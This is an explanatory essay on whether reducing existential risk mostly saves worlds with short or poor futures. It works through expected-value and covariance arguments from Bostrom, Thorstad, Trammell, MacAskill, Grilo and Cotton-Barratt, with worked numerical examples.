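# Whether reducing existential risk mostly saves worlds with short futures

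## What is multiplied when the value of reducing existential risk is estimated?

An existential catastrophe is an event, such as human extinction, after which the future has roughly no value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition most writers start from, also counts disasters that people survive but that permanently ruin their prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. The dangers studied include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the philosophical writing is about how much good it does to reduce this risk slightly, compared with other uses of the same money. The usual method is to multiply two numbers, the second of which may be wrong.

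The multiplication uses two ideas from probability, expected value and conditional probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, imagine a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.01 × £300, or £3. If the ticket carries a two-digit number and the organisers draw the digits one at a time, a match on the first digit raises the chance of winning to one in ten and the expected value to £30. If the first digit doesn't match, the ticket is worth nothing. The one in ten is a conditional probability, which is a probability that takes some further fact as given, and the £30 is a conditional expected value. The £3 was correct before the draw, but anyone who has seen the first digit should use £30 or zero instead.

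### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, retraces the steps. Suppose that one billion people live on Earth at any time, and that this goes on for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some action lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Then

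10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

In Bostrom's estimate, a tiny reduction in existential risk has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people. He calls the scenario behind this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds, either of which could make the future population far larger.

Longtermists, who hold that we should be particularly concerned with how the long-run future goes, find this kind of reasoning compelling because it requires only a large future and the moral claim that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, and because it seems to hold even if the inputs are badly wrong. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, put the expected number of future lives at 10²⁴ or more, then rerun the argument with a "restricted" figure of 10¹⁴, which assumes that people never leave Earth and digital minds never exist.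 Even on the restricted figure, Bostrom's tiny reduction is worth a million lives. They also point out that pessimism about the size of the future lowers the average surprisingly little. Being 50% sure that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% credence in a very large future can multiply it by a hundred.

The argument gets its practical force from a comparison with ordinary charity. Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets as their benchmark, at about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with spending $250 billion on health systems, which they assume would cut a 1-in-22,000 chance of extinction by pandemic over the next century by one per cent. Each $100 then adds 200 million future lives on their main estimate, but only 0.02 on the restricted estimate, slightly fewer than the nets save. Which option does more good therefore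 depends on the size of the future, and on most of the sizes they consider, the health spending does far more.

There is also reason to think the benefit lasts, because extinction is permanent, while the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls around until it drops into a hole and stays there. Preventing extinction is therefore one of the few things a person can do now that will predictably matter in a thousand years.

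Some critics doubt that adding happy people to the world makes it better, or that tiny probabilities of enormous gains should guide decisions. Others grant both premises and check the calculation.

### Which risk, and which future

Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is an absolute reduction, one that takes a fixed number of percentage points off the risk. A relative reduction removes a fraction of whatever risk there is. (A "10% cut" to a risk of 20% leaves 18% if the cut is relative and 10% if it is absolute, so the difference can be large.)

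The reduction must also refer to a period of time. The 10¹⁶ lives all come about only if humanity survives the entire billion years, so the 10⁻⁸ must be a reduction in the total chance of catastrophe over that span. Thorstad objects that people alive now have little control over this total risk, because they can act only on the dangers of this century and perhaps a few more. Humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving a billion years, which is ten million centuries. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, similarly criticizes what he calls, following the philosopher Toby Ord, the trivial model. This model multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the chance of avoiding every catastrophe on the way. Sittler warns that, at worst, its users mistakenly substitute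 this century's risk for the total risk.

A fairly simple fix is to multiply the fall in *this century's* risk by the *expected* value of the future if humanity survives the century. That expected value should already allow for everything that might go wrong later. Careful longtermist work uses something like this simple product. For example, Forethought's *Supplement* to its *Better Futures* essays approximates the value of the future as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, multiplied by the expected value of the future given that humanity survives.

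The size of that expected future depends above all on the risk in later centuries. Let *r* be the per-century risk, the chance of existential catastrophe in a century given that humanity has survived until then, and suppose for now that it never changes. Humanity is then like a person who doesn't age but faces the same chance of dying every year. Such a person has a definite life expectancy, even though the year of their death isn't fixed in advance.

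Suppose the risk *r* is 20% in every century and humanity survives the present one. It then has an 80% chance of completing the next century, a 64% chance of completing the one after, then 51%, 41% and so on. Counting the present century as 1, the expected number of centuries survived is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/0.2 = 5. For any other constant risk, it is 1/*r*.

| Risk per century (*r*) | Expected centuries, counting this one, if humanity survives it | Chance of then surviving ten more |
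|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5 | 11% |
| 1% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99.9% |

Let *v* be the value of one century of human existence, which serves as the unit for other values. Let *W* be the expected value of the future, counted from this century, if humanity survives this century. If the risk is constant and all centuries have equal value, *W* = *v*/*r*. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the source of the symbols *r* and *v*, gives four centuries at 20% risk where the table gives five. Thorstad calculates the value before humanity has faced this century's risk, so his figure is the table's five multiplied by the 80% chance of survival.

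The figures in the table span an enormous range, so the value of reducing risk varies just as widely. With Bostrom's one billion people, *v* is a billion lives. If the 10⁻⁸ is a reduction in this century's risk alone, it is worth 100,000 lives when later centuries each carry a risk of 0.01%, and fifty lives when they each carry 20%.

A risk of 20% is close to some published estimates for this century. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants in a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Neither estimate covers the centuries after 2100. Many people who think the danger is this high also think it will pass, a view called the time of perils hypothesis. If that view is correct, a single constant *r* misdescribes the future.

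### The assumption inside the product

Nobody knows what *r* is now or what it will be later, so an honest estimate has to assign probabilities to several hypotheses about how dangerous our situation is. Philosophers call each hypothesis a world, meaning one way our actual situation might turn out to be. For example, the risk might be 20% a century forever in one world, making *W* 5*v*, and 0.01% in another, making *W* 10,000*v*. Weighting the two equally gives an average of about 5,000*v*, which is far from the value of *W* in either world.

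This is not an objection to averages as such, since nobody could win exactly £3 from the lottery ticket either. The problem comes from multiplying two separate averages. Let *D* be how far an action lowers the chance of catastrophe this century in a given world. *D* can vary between worlds, as *W* does, and it must be tiny where there was hardly any danger to begin with. The simple product multiplies the average of *D* over all the worlds by the average of *W* over the worlds that survive. This gives the right answer if *D* and *W* are unrelated, but too high an answer if they tend to move in opposite directions.

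A world is rescued if the action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened there. All of the action's survival benefit lies in rescued worlds, because everywhere else humanity survives or perishes regardless. When the action is small, nearly all of the worlds that survive the century would have survived without it, so the average future of surviving worlds is mostly the future of worlds that didn't need the action. Using the simple product assumes that rescued worlds have that same average future.

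Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) drew attention to this gap between the value of the future and its value given that somebody averted a catastrophe. Thorstad finds an instance of it in Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's published estimate of the value of biosecurity. They separately estimate the number of biological catastrophes expected per century and the number of life-years lost in each, then multiply the two. Thorstad objects in a footnote that these quantities are "strongly inversely correlated", since riskier futures contain fewer expected lives, and that a sound model would have to estimate them together.

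In one longtermist illustration, Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected future population of 100 trillion. They credit an asteroid-deflection system that would cost $20 billion and lower this century's risk of extinction by one in two million with saving 50 million lives, at $400 each. The expected population of 100 trillion comes entirely from the one-in-a-thousand case in which humanity lasts a billion years, so the calculation is right if the worlds that the system saves have the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting that long. This may well be true for asteroids, because an asteroid on a collision course is little evidence of how dangerous the people on the planet are. It is much less obvious for risks that humans create.

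A version of this problem is familiar in medicine. Gouda, Critchley and colleagues (2012), in *Why choice of metric matters in public health analyses*, examined a model of American heart-disease deaths in which a healthy man of sixty can expect 19.9 more years and one who has survived a heart attack only 9.7. Anyone who credits each patient saved by treatment with a healthy man's remaining years will therefore claim about twice the true benefit. The correction can be smaller. Ferenci (2021), in *Different approaches to quantify years of life lost from COVID-19*, found that allowing for the other illnesses of Hungarians who died of COVID-19 lowered the loss per death from 10.5 years to 9.2.

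The question is how much future a world can expect after being saved from ending this century, and how far that falls short of the average used in the usual estimate. Doctors can look up how long heart patients live, but no such records exist for civilisations that narrowly escaped destruction, so the answer has to come from argument and explicit models of risk.

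## Why might a rescued world differ from an average one?

By 2018, people who accepted longtermist reasoning commonly raised two objections to putting existential risk first. The future might contain more pain than pleasure, and the same money might do more good by improving the future than by making sure there is one. The economist Philip Trammell added a third in *Which World Gets Saved*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists. He pointed out that the future could be very valuable on average and still be worth much less in the cases where someone has just saved it. He thought this was obvious once stated, but the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord both told him they hadn't thought of it.

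An effort to prevent nuclear war, for example, rescues only worlds that would otherwise have had one, so its value depends on how those worlds turn out. Nobody knows how prone to nuclear war our own world is, but the more prone a world is, the more likely it is to need rescuing. The rescued worlds are therefore more war-prone, on average, than we take our own to be, which Trammell said in reply to a reader "doesn't bode well for the future".

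Trammell acknowledges that "we will never find out" whether a particular effort prevented a war. The estimate does not depend on finding out, because people have to make it in advance, and they only need to ask which worlds would benefit if the effort worked.

Trammell's argument covers wars that never start as well as disasters that a civilisation survives but never recovers from. In an extreme case, a bunker stocked with food saves the world only after bombs have destroyed most of it, so nobody would expect much of what follows. If the war never starts, the saved world might be undamaged, but it would still probably be more prone to war than we had thought.

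Trammell's own example concerns human nature. Perhaps the psychologist Steven Pinker is right that violence is in long-term decline, and the decline will continue until people live in permanent peace. Or perhaps some anger and impulsiveness will always remain, however good the circumstances, and will keep causing wars. (Trammell later made this violent hypothesis more concrete by suggesting that people might never get below, say, one world war per century.) Suppose that the future would be very good under the peaceful hypothesis and worse than nothing under the violent one. Then the chance that a war will wipe out humanity is a comfort, since war mainly threatens the world that would go badly. Trammell compares it to a fuse, which cuts off the electricity before the house burns down.

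An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so asteroid defence saves average worlds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear danger, disproportionately saves violent ones. Someone who thought the peaceful hypothesis more likely could therefore expect the future to be good on the whole and support asteroid defence, but oppose efforts to prevent nuclear war. Few people would go that far, and the argument doesn't depend on this view. If the future is good under both hypotheses but better under the peaceful one, preventing a nuclear war is still worthwhile, but less valuable than preventing an equally likely asteroid impact.

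Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people who want to maximise total welfare can simplify their task to minimising existential risk. If Trammell is right, this simplification may fail, because equal reductions in risk can differ greatly in value depending on the danger.

The method of rescue also matters. Trammell asks how encouraged we should be when an effort succeeds by making people more cooperative. In the comments below the post, he answers favourably for one such effort, persuading people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. This lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it makes people kinder, so the worlds it saves are disproportionately good.

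### A shorter future or a worse one

Another war may destroy Trammell's violent world a century or two after the rescue, and that world is an unpleasant place to live while it lasts. Either problem could occur without the other, since a peaceful and prosperous civilisation might be fragile for technical reasons, and a cruel one might last for a billion years. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that a world in need of rescue is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or badly steered, and also to be "vulnerable in the long run".

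Forethought's supplement to those essays, by MacAskill and Trammell, mostly discusses the idea of a worse future. They suspect that a world with a high risk of catastrophe is "probably a shambles in other ways, too", and they illustrate this with an imaginary well-run world and a badly run one. In a footnote, they add that a dangerous world may also be one where people make terrible threats or cause suffering on a vast scale. On some moral views, preventing the catastrophe could then be bad, even if one thinks the future is good on average.

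All this requires a link between how dangerous a world is and how well its people would use a long future. The link is plausible if the danger comes from hatred or incompetence, but much weaker if it comes from a technical problem that turned out to be hard.

A rescued world can be expected to have a *shorter* future than an average one if danger tends to persist, as MacAskill and Trammell explain in two footnotes. We don't know how high the yearly risk of catastrophe is or will soon be. Worlds where it is high have more catastrophes, so they contain most of the preventable ones. If someone does prevent a catastrophe, it was probably in such a world, and the risk there is probably still high the year after. The effect can be strong. Suppose we think yearly risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely. The riskier world is a hundred times as likely to suffer a catastrophe in any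 given year, so it accounts for 99% of the chance that there is a catastrophe to prevent.

They conclude that a world in which someone has prevented a catastrophe is less likely than we would have thought to survive the rest of this century, so raising the chance of getting through the century may be harder than it looks. Such a world is also less likely to survive the centuries after that. The supplement's main calculation leaves out this second effect, because it assumes for simplicity that the chance of surviving later centuries is the same whatever anyone does now. Without that assumption, they note, preventing a catastrophe would be worth even less.

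A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* used bioterrorism to illustrate why danger would persist after a rescue. If spending on defences against bioterrorism prevents human extinction, then the world contains people who want to cause massive harm and are able to. They could turn to another technology next, and defences designed for today's biological techniques may be useless against it. Another commenter mentioned Pinker's observation that very few people commit acts of terrorism, although one person with a car or some poison could easily do great damage. That is a reason to think this kind of rescue is unlikely, but it doesn't make the rescued world any safer, because that world has already produced at least one person willing to commit such an act.

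MacAskill's essays compare preventing catastrophes with improving the futures in which humanity survives, and they leave the length of the future to the footnotes. A reader of the forum post announcing them objected that getting through one century isn't enough if the risk stays high afterwards. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, replied that high risk in later centuries lowers the value of both kinds of work equally, which would justify leaving the issue in the footnotes. His reply is true within any one world but not across all the worlds we might be in, for a reason he gives in those footnotes. Most rescues happen in worlds where later risk is high, whereas improvements to the future have value only in worlds that survive, which tend to be safer. In the same discussion he called the argument about rescued worlds "a bit of a throwaway argument", but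 "potentially Big if true".

Rescued worlds have short futures only if we are unsure how dangerous our world is and the danger lasts. If we already knew the risk exactly, we would learn nothing about it from a rescue. Most of the objections readers made in 2018 were that one of these conditions doesn't hold.

### Does a near-catastrophe show anything lasting?

One commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* objected that Trammell's example treats human nature as fixed. Someone about to start a nuclear war may have been an unusual person or may have been responding to an unusual situation. Even if most people today would have done the same, people change. The commenter cited evidence that culture affects even whether a person falls for an optical illusion. The scientific study of how to change behaviour is also young, and people might learn to temper violent inclinations within decades and do far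 more within centuries, perhaps by altering human biology. A narrowly averted war would then be strong evidence about present behaviour but weak evidence about the long run. The commenter worried that giving Trammell's argument too much weight would be like letting a child keep a gun because, if something went wrong, it would show that the child had always been reckless.

Trammell accepted this as "a good argument against putting much stock in" the nuclear example, but replied that the value of a rescued world might depend on other things, such as how technology develops. The commenter doubted this because people decide how to use what they build, even though physics limits what they can build.

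This seems too quick, since physics also determines how easy it is to destroy a civilisation. A later comment in the same discussion brings up Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people had first greatly changed policing and global government. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, the average person's good nature wouldn't protect civilisation much.

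The malleability of human nature is still a serious objection to the idea that rescued worlds have short futures, because a rescued world only needs to last until people have made it safe. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and people need two more centuries to become reliably peaceful. The world then has a 64% chance of lasting until they succeed, and can expect a long future afterwards. A rescue there is worth well over half as much as one in a world that is already safe. If people never become peaceful and the risk stays at 20%, the world can expect to last only five centuries. This objection is in effect a version of the time of perils hypothesis in which human nature improves.

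Another commenter said that much of the risk comes from accidents, which don't show that people are violent. Trammell partly agreed. He said that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work still disproportionately saves violent worlds as long as some of it is against deliberate attacks, but he granted that there might not be much difference between its work and asteroid defence after all. He may have conceded more than he needed to. An accidental war would be little evidence that people are violent, but it would suggest that many missiles are ready to launch and that the safeguards are poor. Preventing one accident fixes neither problem, so the rescued world is probably still more fragile than average, even though it may be no more violent.

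There would be no reason to expect a rescued world to differ from an average one if the catastrophe depended on pure chance at known odds. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely (I)*, a post about worlds that survive against the odds, gives an example in which humanity's survival depends entirely on the random numbers from which one AI system's training starts, with a 1% chance that they are good ones. Most of the surviving worlds would then be ordinary except for their luck. A world rescued after an unlucky draw would be ordinary too, because a single draw at known odds reveals nothing else about the world. The post suggests, however, that survival against the odds would usually have a less ordinary explanation. Accidental nuclear war doesn't fit the exception either, because nobody knows its odds.

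A different commenter guessed that "we don't have to think much about which world we're saving". On this view, the value of the long run depends mostly on very general facts, such as that people and other agents usually seek what makes them happy, and that there's little reason to think pain is easier to create than pleasure. Trammell found it "totally plausible" that a full analysis would support this, but thought someone should do the analysis first. The two agreed on a compromise in which some people do the philosophy while most work to prevent catastrophes that would cut it short. If the commenter is right, rescued worlds will be about as pleasant as other worlds, but they could still be short-lived, because people who seek happiness can still have wars and accidents.

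A more hopeful suggestion was to treat our own efforts as evidence. If people today choose to restrain those who would cause a catastrophe, people in later centuries may well do the same. Trammell took no position, because the answer depends on a dispute in decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, people should treat their own choices as evidence about the world they live in, while under causal decision theory they should count only the effects of those choices. Suppose saving the world would do more harm than good in expectation, but a person's decision to try is a good sign about the future. Trying could then be the right choice under evidential decision theory, but not under causal decision theory.

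### Could danger and value go together?

If one particular effort proves decisive, that may be a bad sign, because it means nobody else had dealt with the problem. MacAskill made this point in 2025 in reply to a commenter, Ben West. West's estimate of the danger from AI depends largely on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment) and how likely AI is to rapidly improve its own software. Neither seemed to him to have much to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill replied that if the effort succeeded, the problem can't have been impossible, yet nobody else had solved it. A well-functioning civilisation would already have done so, which suggests that the rescued world is "pretty messed up".

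His answer includes a useful correction. Rescued worlds are more dangerous than average, but they aren't the most dangerous, because no effort can save a world that is certain to perish. *D*, the fall in risk, is zero there, just as it is in a perfectly safe world. Lukas Gloor, commenting on *Which World Gets Saved* in 2022, similarly suggested that research on alignment matters most if the problem is neither too hard nor too easy. (Gloor also wrote that he often used Trammell's reasoning but wasn't sure he ever got a useful conclusion from it.)

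The rest of MacAskill's answer is less convincing. Thousands of people might work sensibly on a problem and fall just short because it was very hard. One more contribution would then make the difference, even though nobody had been incompetent.

Something that makes a world dangerous might also make its future better. A commenter, Larks, suggested competition as an example. Rivalry between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, but it also raises the risk from AI. A world with a single all-powerful ruler might be more likely to survive but have a less valuable future. If so, a rescued world would tend to be more competitive than average, and its future more valuable. MacAskill agreed about the history but thought it a poor guide to a world with very advanced AI. Liberal democracies did well partly because they were good at science and economic growth, and he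 doesn't expect societies to differ in that way in the future. He said he was "really torn" about whether power should be centralised.

The supplement gives its own counterexample, which concerns computing. Nobody knows how much a computer could accomplish with a given number of arithmetical operations if it ran the best possible programs. If the answer is far more than today's programs achieve, AI systems could reach dangerous abilities faster, and an AI takeover would be more likely. But the same efficiency would let a future civilisation create more value with each computer. If someone prevented an AI takeover, they probably did so in one of these high-efficiency worlds, so the future they saved would be more valuable than average.

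Forethought's supplement scores each future as a fraction of the best that humanity could feasibly reach. High efficiency would raise that maximum too, so if the maximum were updated to reflect the rescue, a rescued world could have a much larger future without a better score. The supplement therefore keeps the maximum at the value estimated before taking the rescue into account, so that a larger future counts as a better one.

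They still give the example less weight than the argument that dangerous worlds go badly, because they are unsure how strongly efficiency affects either the risk of takeover or the value of the future. They acknowledge that this is debatable. The example depends on both effects, so it fails if either one is weak.

High efficiency also raises the value of each century, but it doesn't make the future longer. A rescued world with ten times the usual value per century but a hundredth of the usual expected length would be worth only a tenth as much as an average one. But if humanity faces the danger of an AI takeover only once, the rescued world could have a future of normal length, and it would then be worth ten times as much as an average one.

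## How is the expected future of a rescued world calculated?

Hatred and incompetence would make dangerous worlds worse than average, while competition and efficient computing might make them better. To compare such effects, we need to know how strongly *D*, the reduction in this century's risk, increases or decreases with *W*, the value of the future if humanity survives the century. The covariance of *D* and *W* measures this, and we can use it to derive the expected future of a rescued world in a few lines of algebra.

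### From one world to the average

If a world has probability *p* of being the one we live in and its risk this century is *r*, it adds *p*(1 − *r*)*W* to the expected value of the future. An action that lowers the risk by *D* increases this to *p*(1 − *r* + *D*)*W*, a gain of *pDW*. Adding up the gains from all the worlds gives E[*D·W*], where E[ ] means the average over all worlds, weighted by probability.

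This assumes that the action changes only the chance of surviving the century and leaves *W* unchanged in each world. If the action also made governments permanently wiser, that benefit would have to be counted separately.

The action's overall chance of preventing a catastrophe is E[*D*]. Dividing the gain by this chance gives the expected future of a rescued world, E[*D·W*]/E[*D*]. This is an average of *W* in which each world is weighted by its probability times *D*. Someone who learned only that the action had prevented a catastrophe would assign the worlds these same relative weights under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

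Each world's *D* lies some distance above or below the average *D*, and its *W* lies some distance above or below the average *W*. The covariance is the product of these two differences, averaged over all the worlds. If the action works best where the future is poor, one difference is usually positive when the other is negative, so the covariance is negative. If *D* and *W* are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel and the covariance is zero.

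Call the two differences *d* and *w*, so that *D* = E[*D*] + *d* and *W* = E[*W*] + *w*. Multiplying these gives

*D·W* = E[*D*]·E[*W*] + E[*D*]·*w* + E[*W*]·*d* + *d·w*.

Both *d* and *w* average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when we average over all the worlds. The average of *d·w* is the covariance, which leaves

E[*D·W*] = E[*D*]·E[*W*] + Cov(*D*, *W*).

Dividing by E[*D*] gives

expected future of a rescued world = E[*W*] + Cov(*D*, *W*)/E[*D*].

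The last term corrects for the kind of world that the action tends to save. It depends on the relative size of the action's effect in different worlds. Doubling the effect in every world doubles both the covariance and E[*D*], so the correction stays the same. The formula doesn't require danger to cause a poor future or the reverse, since a common cause of both, such as bad government, is enough.

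### A well-run world and a badly run one

MacAskill and Trammell quantify their suspicion that dangerous worlds go badly. They measure a future's value as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of the futures we might get. They assume our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, its risk of existential catastrophe this century is 2%, and its future if it survives is worth 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38%, and its future if it survives is worth 1%. Averaged across the two cases, the risk is 20% and the value of the future is 10%.

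Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened but for a successful intervention. Before we heard this, the chance that our world was badly run and headed for catastrophe was 0.5 × 38%, or 19%. The chance that it was well run and headed for catastrophe was 0.5 × 2%, or 1%. Our world is therefore 95% likely to be badly run, since 19 of those 20 percentage points belong to the badly run state. The expected future falls from 10% to

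0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Lowering the average risk by one percentage point is worth about a fifth of what we would have estimated using the 10%.

The covariance formula gives the same answer. Suppose the action removes a tenth of the risk, which is 3.8 points in the badly run world and 0.2 in the well-run one, or 2 points on average. In the badly run world, *D* is 1.8 points above its average and *W* is 9 points below. In the well-run world, *D* is 1.8 points below and *W* is 9 points above. Multiplying the two deviations gives −16.2 in each world, so the covariance is −16.2. Dividing it by the average *D* of 2 gives −8.1, and adding that to the average *W* of 10 gives 1.9.

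Although 95% of the rescues happen in the badly run world, they account for only half of the action's value. The other 5% account for the rest, because the well-run world's future is nineteen times as valuable.

The example contains three different averages, which are easy to confuse:

| Worlds included | Chance that the world is well run | Average future |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 50% | 10% |
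| Worlds that survive the century | 61% | 12.0% |
| Rescued worlds | 5% | 1.9% |

The surviving worlds do better than the average over all worlds because well-run worlds are more likely to survive. The usual estimate, like Forethought's, uses the expected future *given survival*, so the right figure here is 12.0% rather than 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, the future in this example is worth 9.6%, whereas using 10% would give only 8%. The expected future given survival is worth about 6.3 times as much as the rescued world's future, rather than the 5.3 times that the 10% figure would give.

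If an action removes the same fraction of the risk everywhere, it rescues a random sample of the worlds that would otherwise have perished. In the example, the 80% of worlds that survive have an average future of 12.0%, while the 20% that perish would have had an average of 1.9%. The average across all worlds is 10%.

The correction still applies when the overall risk is low. If both risks were a tenth as high, at 0.2% and 3.8%, the rescued worlds would still be worth 1.9%, and the survivors would be worth 10.2%. The gap depends on how much more dangerous one world is than the other.

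If the more dangerous world had the better future, the covariance would be positive. Swapping the two futures in the example would make a rescued world worth 18.1%, nearly twice the average over all worlds. With two equally likely worlds, a positive covariance can at most double the value, since neither future can be worth more than twice their average, while a negative covariance can reduce it by any factor.

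### Where the action works

The 1.9% depends on an assumption that MacAskill and Trammell make in a footnote, that the chance of a rescue in each world is proportional to the risk there. This is true of a relative reduction, such as a safeguard that would stop one catastrophe in ten in any world. Other actions may work differently. All three actions in this table lower the average risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%:

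| How the action lowers risk | Fall in the well-run world | Fall in the badly run world | Expected future of a rescued world |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same fraction everywhere | 0.10 points | 1.90 points | 1.9% |
| Most where survival is finely balanced | 0.15 points | 1.85 points | 2.4% |
| By the same number of points everywhere | 1 point | 1 point | 10% |

If the risk falls by the same number of points everywhere, *D* doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and a rescued world is an average one. This pattern is implausible for most dangers that people create. Work to prevent war, for example, would have to prevent as many catastrophes in a peaceful world as in a violent one. Even if the pattern held, the usual estimate would be a fifth too high, because it uses the surviving worlds' 12.0%.

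The usual estimate is more accurate for dangers from outside. Suppose that both worlds also face a 1% chance of a devastating asteroid impact, regardless of how well they are run. Removing that danger raises the chance of survival by 0.98 percentage points in the well-run world and 0.62 in the badly run one, because a world saved from the asteroid may still destroy itself. *D* is then proportional to the chance of surviving everything else. The rescued worlds are worth 12.0% on average, the same as the survivors, so the usual estimate is exactly right in this case.

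The middle row of the table is for actions that matter most where the problem is neither too hard nor too easy. Gloor suggested in the comments on *Which World Gets Saved* that alignment research is like this. We can represent such actions simply by making *D* proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), which is highest when the risk is 50% and zero when catastrophe is impossible or certain. An action has this effect if it lowers the *odds* of catastrophe, *r*/(1 − *r*), by the same small fraction in every world. In the example, the badly run world then gets twelve times the reduction that the well-run world gets, compared with nineteen times for a relative reduction. The answer rises only from 1.9% to 2.4%, because the badly run world's 38% risk is close to an even chance.

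The result is very different if the badly run world is nearly doomed. If its risk were 98%, *r*(1 − *r*) would be the same for both worlds, because the well-run world's risk is 2%, and a rescued world would again be worth 10%. At a risk of 99%, a rescued world would be better than average, at 13%. Very dangerous worlds therefore lower the average only if the action has a reasonable chance of saving them. At 98%, though, the usual estimate would still be nearly double the correct figure, because almost all the survivors would be well run and their average future would be 18.6%.

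The pattern matters less as the action gets larger. The well-run world has only two percentage points of risk to remove, so any large fall in the average risk must come mostly from the badly run world. Suppose an effort halves the average risk, from 20% to 10%. Even if it removes all of the well-run world's risk, nine-tenths of the rescues are in the badly run world, and a rescued world is worth at most 2.8%. Someone who hopes to remove a large part of the total risk therefore can't avoid the correction by choosing a different kind of action.

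### Could a rescue merely postpone extinction?

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues for a much larger correction. He begins with a kind of calculation he used to accept. A dollar spent on reducing existential risk might lower the chance of extinction in the next few decades by about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and he estimates the expected size of the future at 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. The product is 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar.

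He objects that the only obvious effect of preventing an early extinction is to make the *worst* futures less likely. He expects nearly all of the probability taken from them to go to futures that are only slightly better. If the danger is extinction before 2050, a slightly better future is one in which the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to a pen that disappears from a desk while its owner is away for ten minutes. The pen could have travelled 180 million kilometres at the speed of light, but it is probably somewhere in the house.

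In the comments, Grilo illustrates the objection with 101 possible futures, numbered from 0 to 100. Future 0 is extinction in 2025 and is worth 0, future 1 is worth 9, future 2 is worth 99, and so on up to future 100, which is worth about 10¹⁰⁰. If all the probability taken from future 0 goes to future 1, even lowering the probability of extinction from 1 to 0 is worth only 9.

Grilo accepts that the future is astronomically valuable on average. If *D* and *W* were independent, the future of a rescued world would be astronomically valuable too. His conclusion therefore requires a negative covariance large enough to cancel almost all of E[*W*], so *D* must be practically zero in every world with a great future. This is a far stronger claim than saying that rescued worlds are more fragile than average.

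The value of a rescue is also very sensitive to how the probability moves. If the probability taken from future 0 were spread evenly over the other hundred futures, a rescue would be worth about 10⁹⁸. If all but a millionth of it went to future 1 and the rest to future 100, a rescue would still be worth 10⁹⁴. Grilo gets a negligible value by assuming that the added probability shrinks exponentially as the value of the future increases. He says he has no strong view about the exact shape and that exponential decay is common in many contexts. But a decline that fast needs justification, because many slower ones would leave an astronomical value.

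Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied at Grilo's request, agreed that some of the probability would go to worlds where extinction comes a little later, but called it "a wild assumption" that all of it would. He considered a hypothetical new danger with a 1% chance of instantly ending the universe and no other effects. Adding it would lower the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must raise that value by the same amount. Anyone who denies that preventing extinction has astronomical value must then hold that the near-term risk is astronomically small, that real dangers differ importantly from the hypothetical one, or that the future's expected value isn't astronomical.

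Grilo chose the second option. He puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, which is low, but still too high for the first option. He agreed with the arithmetic of the test case, but thought such a danger would be practically impossible to remove, because risks become harder to reduce as they get briefer and as more is at stake.

Difficulty alone can't support his conclusion. If a risk is hard to reduce, a dollar buys a smaller *D*, but the future of a rescued world is as large as before. For his conclusion to hold, the difficulty would have to be greater in worlds with larger futures. Cotton-Barratt granted that high stakes and difficulty might go together in general, perhaps because altruists have already taken the easy opportunities to do a lot of good. But he described this as a correlation and not a cause, since raising the stakes alone wouldn't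 make a danger harder to remove. He also doubted that altruists had already taken the easy opportunities in some of the cases under discussion.

The imaginary danger is a good counterexample to the claim that preventing extinction can *never* have astronomical value. We can conclude less from it about real dangers because, like the asteroid, it strikes every world alike, so the worlds it threatens are no more fragile than the ones that survive.

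Two other analogies have the same strength and weakness. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet medical care during birth can change life expectancy by far more than that. Grilo replied that the proportions are much more extreme for humanity, since he thinks a year contains only about 10⁻⁴³ of the value of the expected future. Larks imagined protecting someone from a bullet that would take about a thousandth of a second to pass through the body. Protection for that thousandth of a second could give the person another fifty years.

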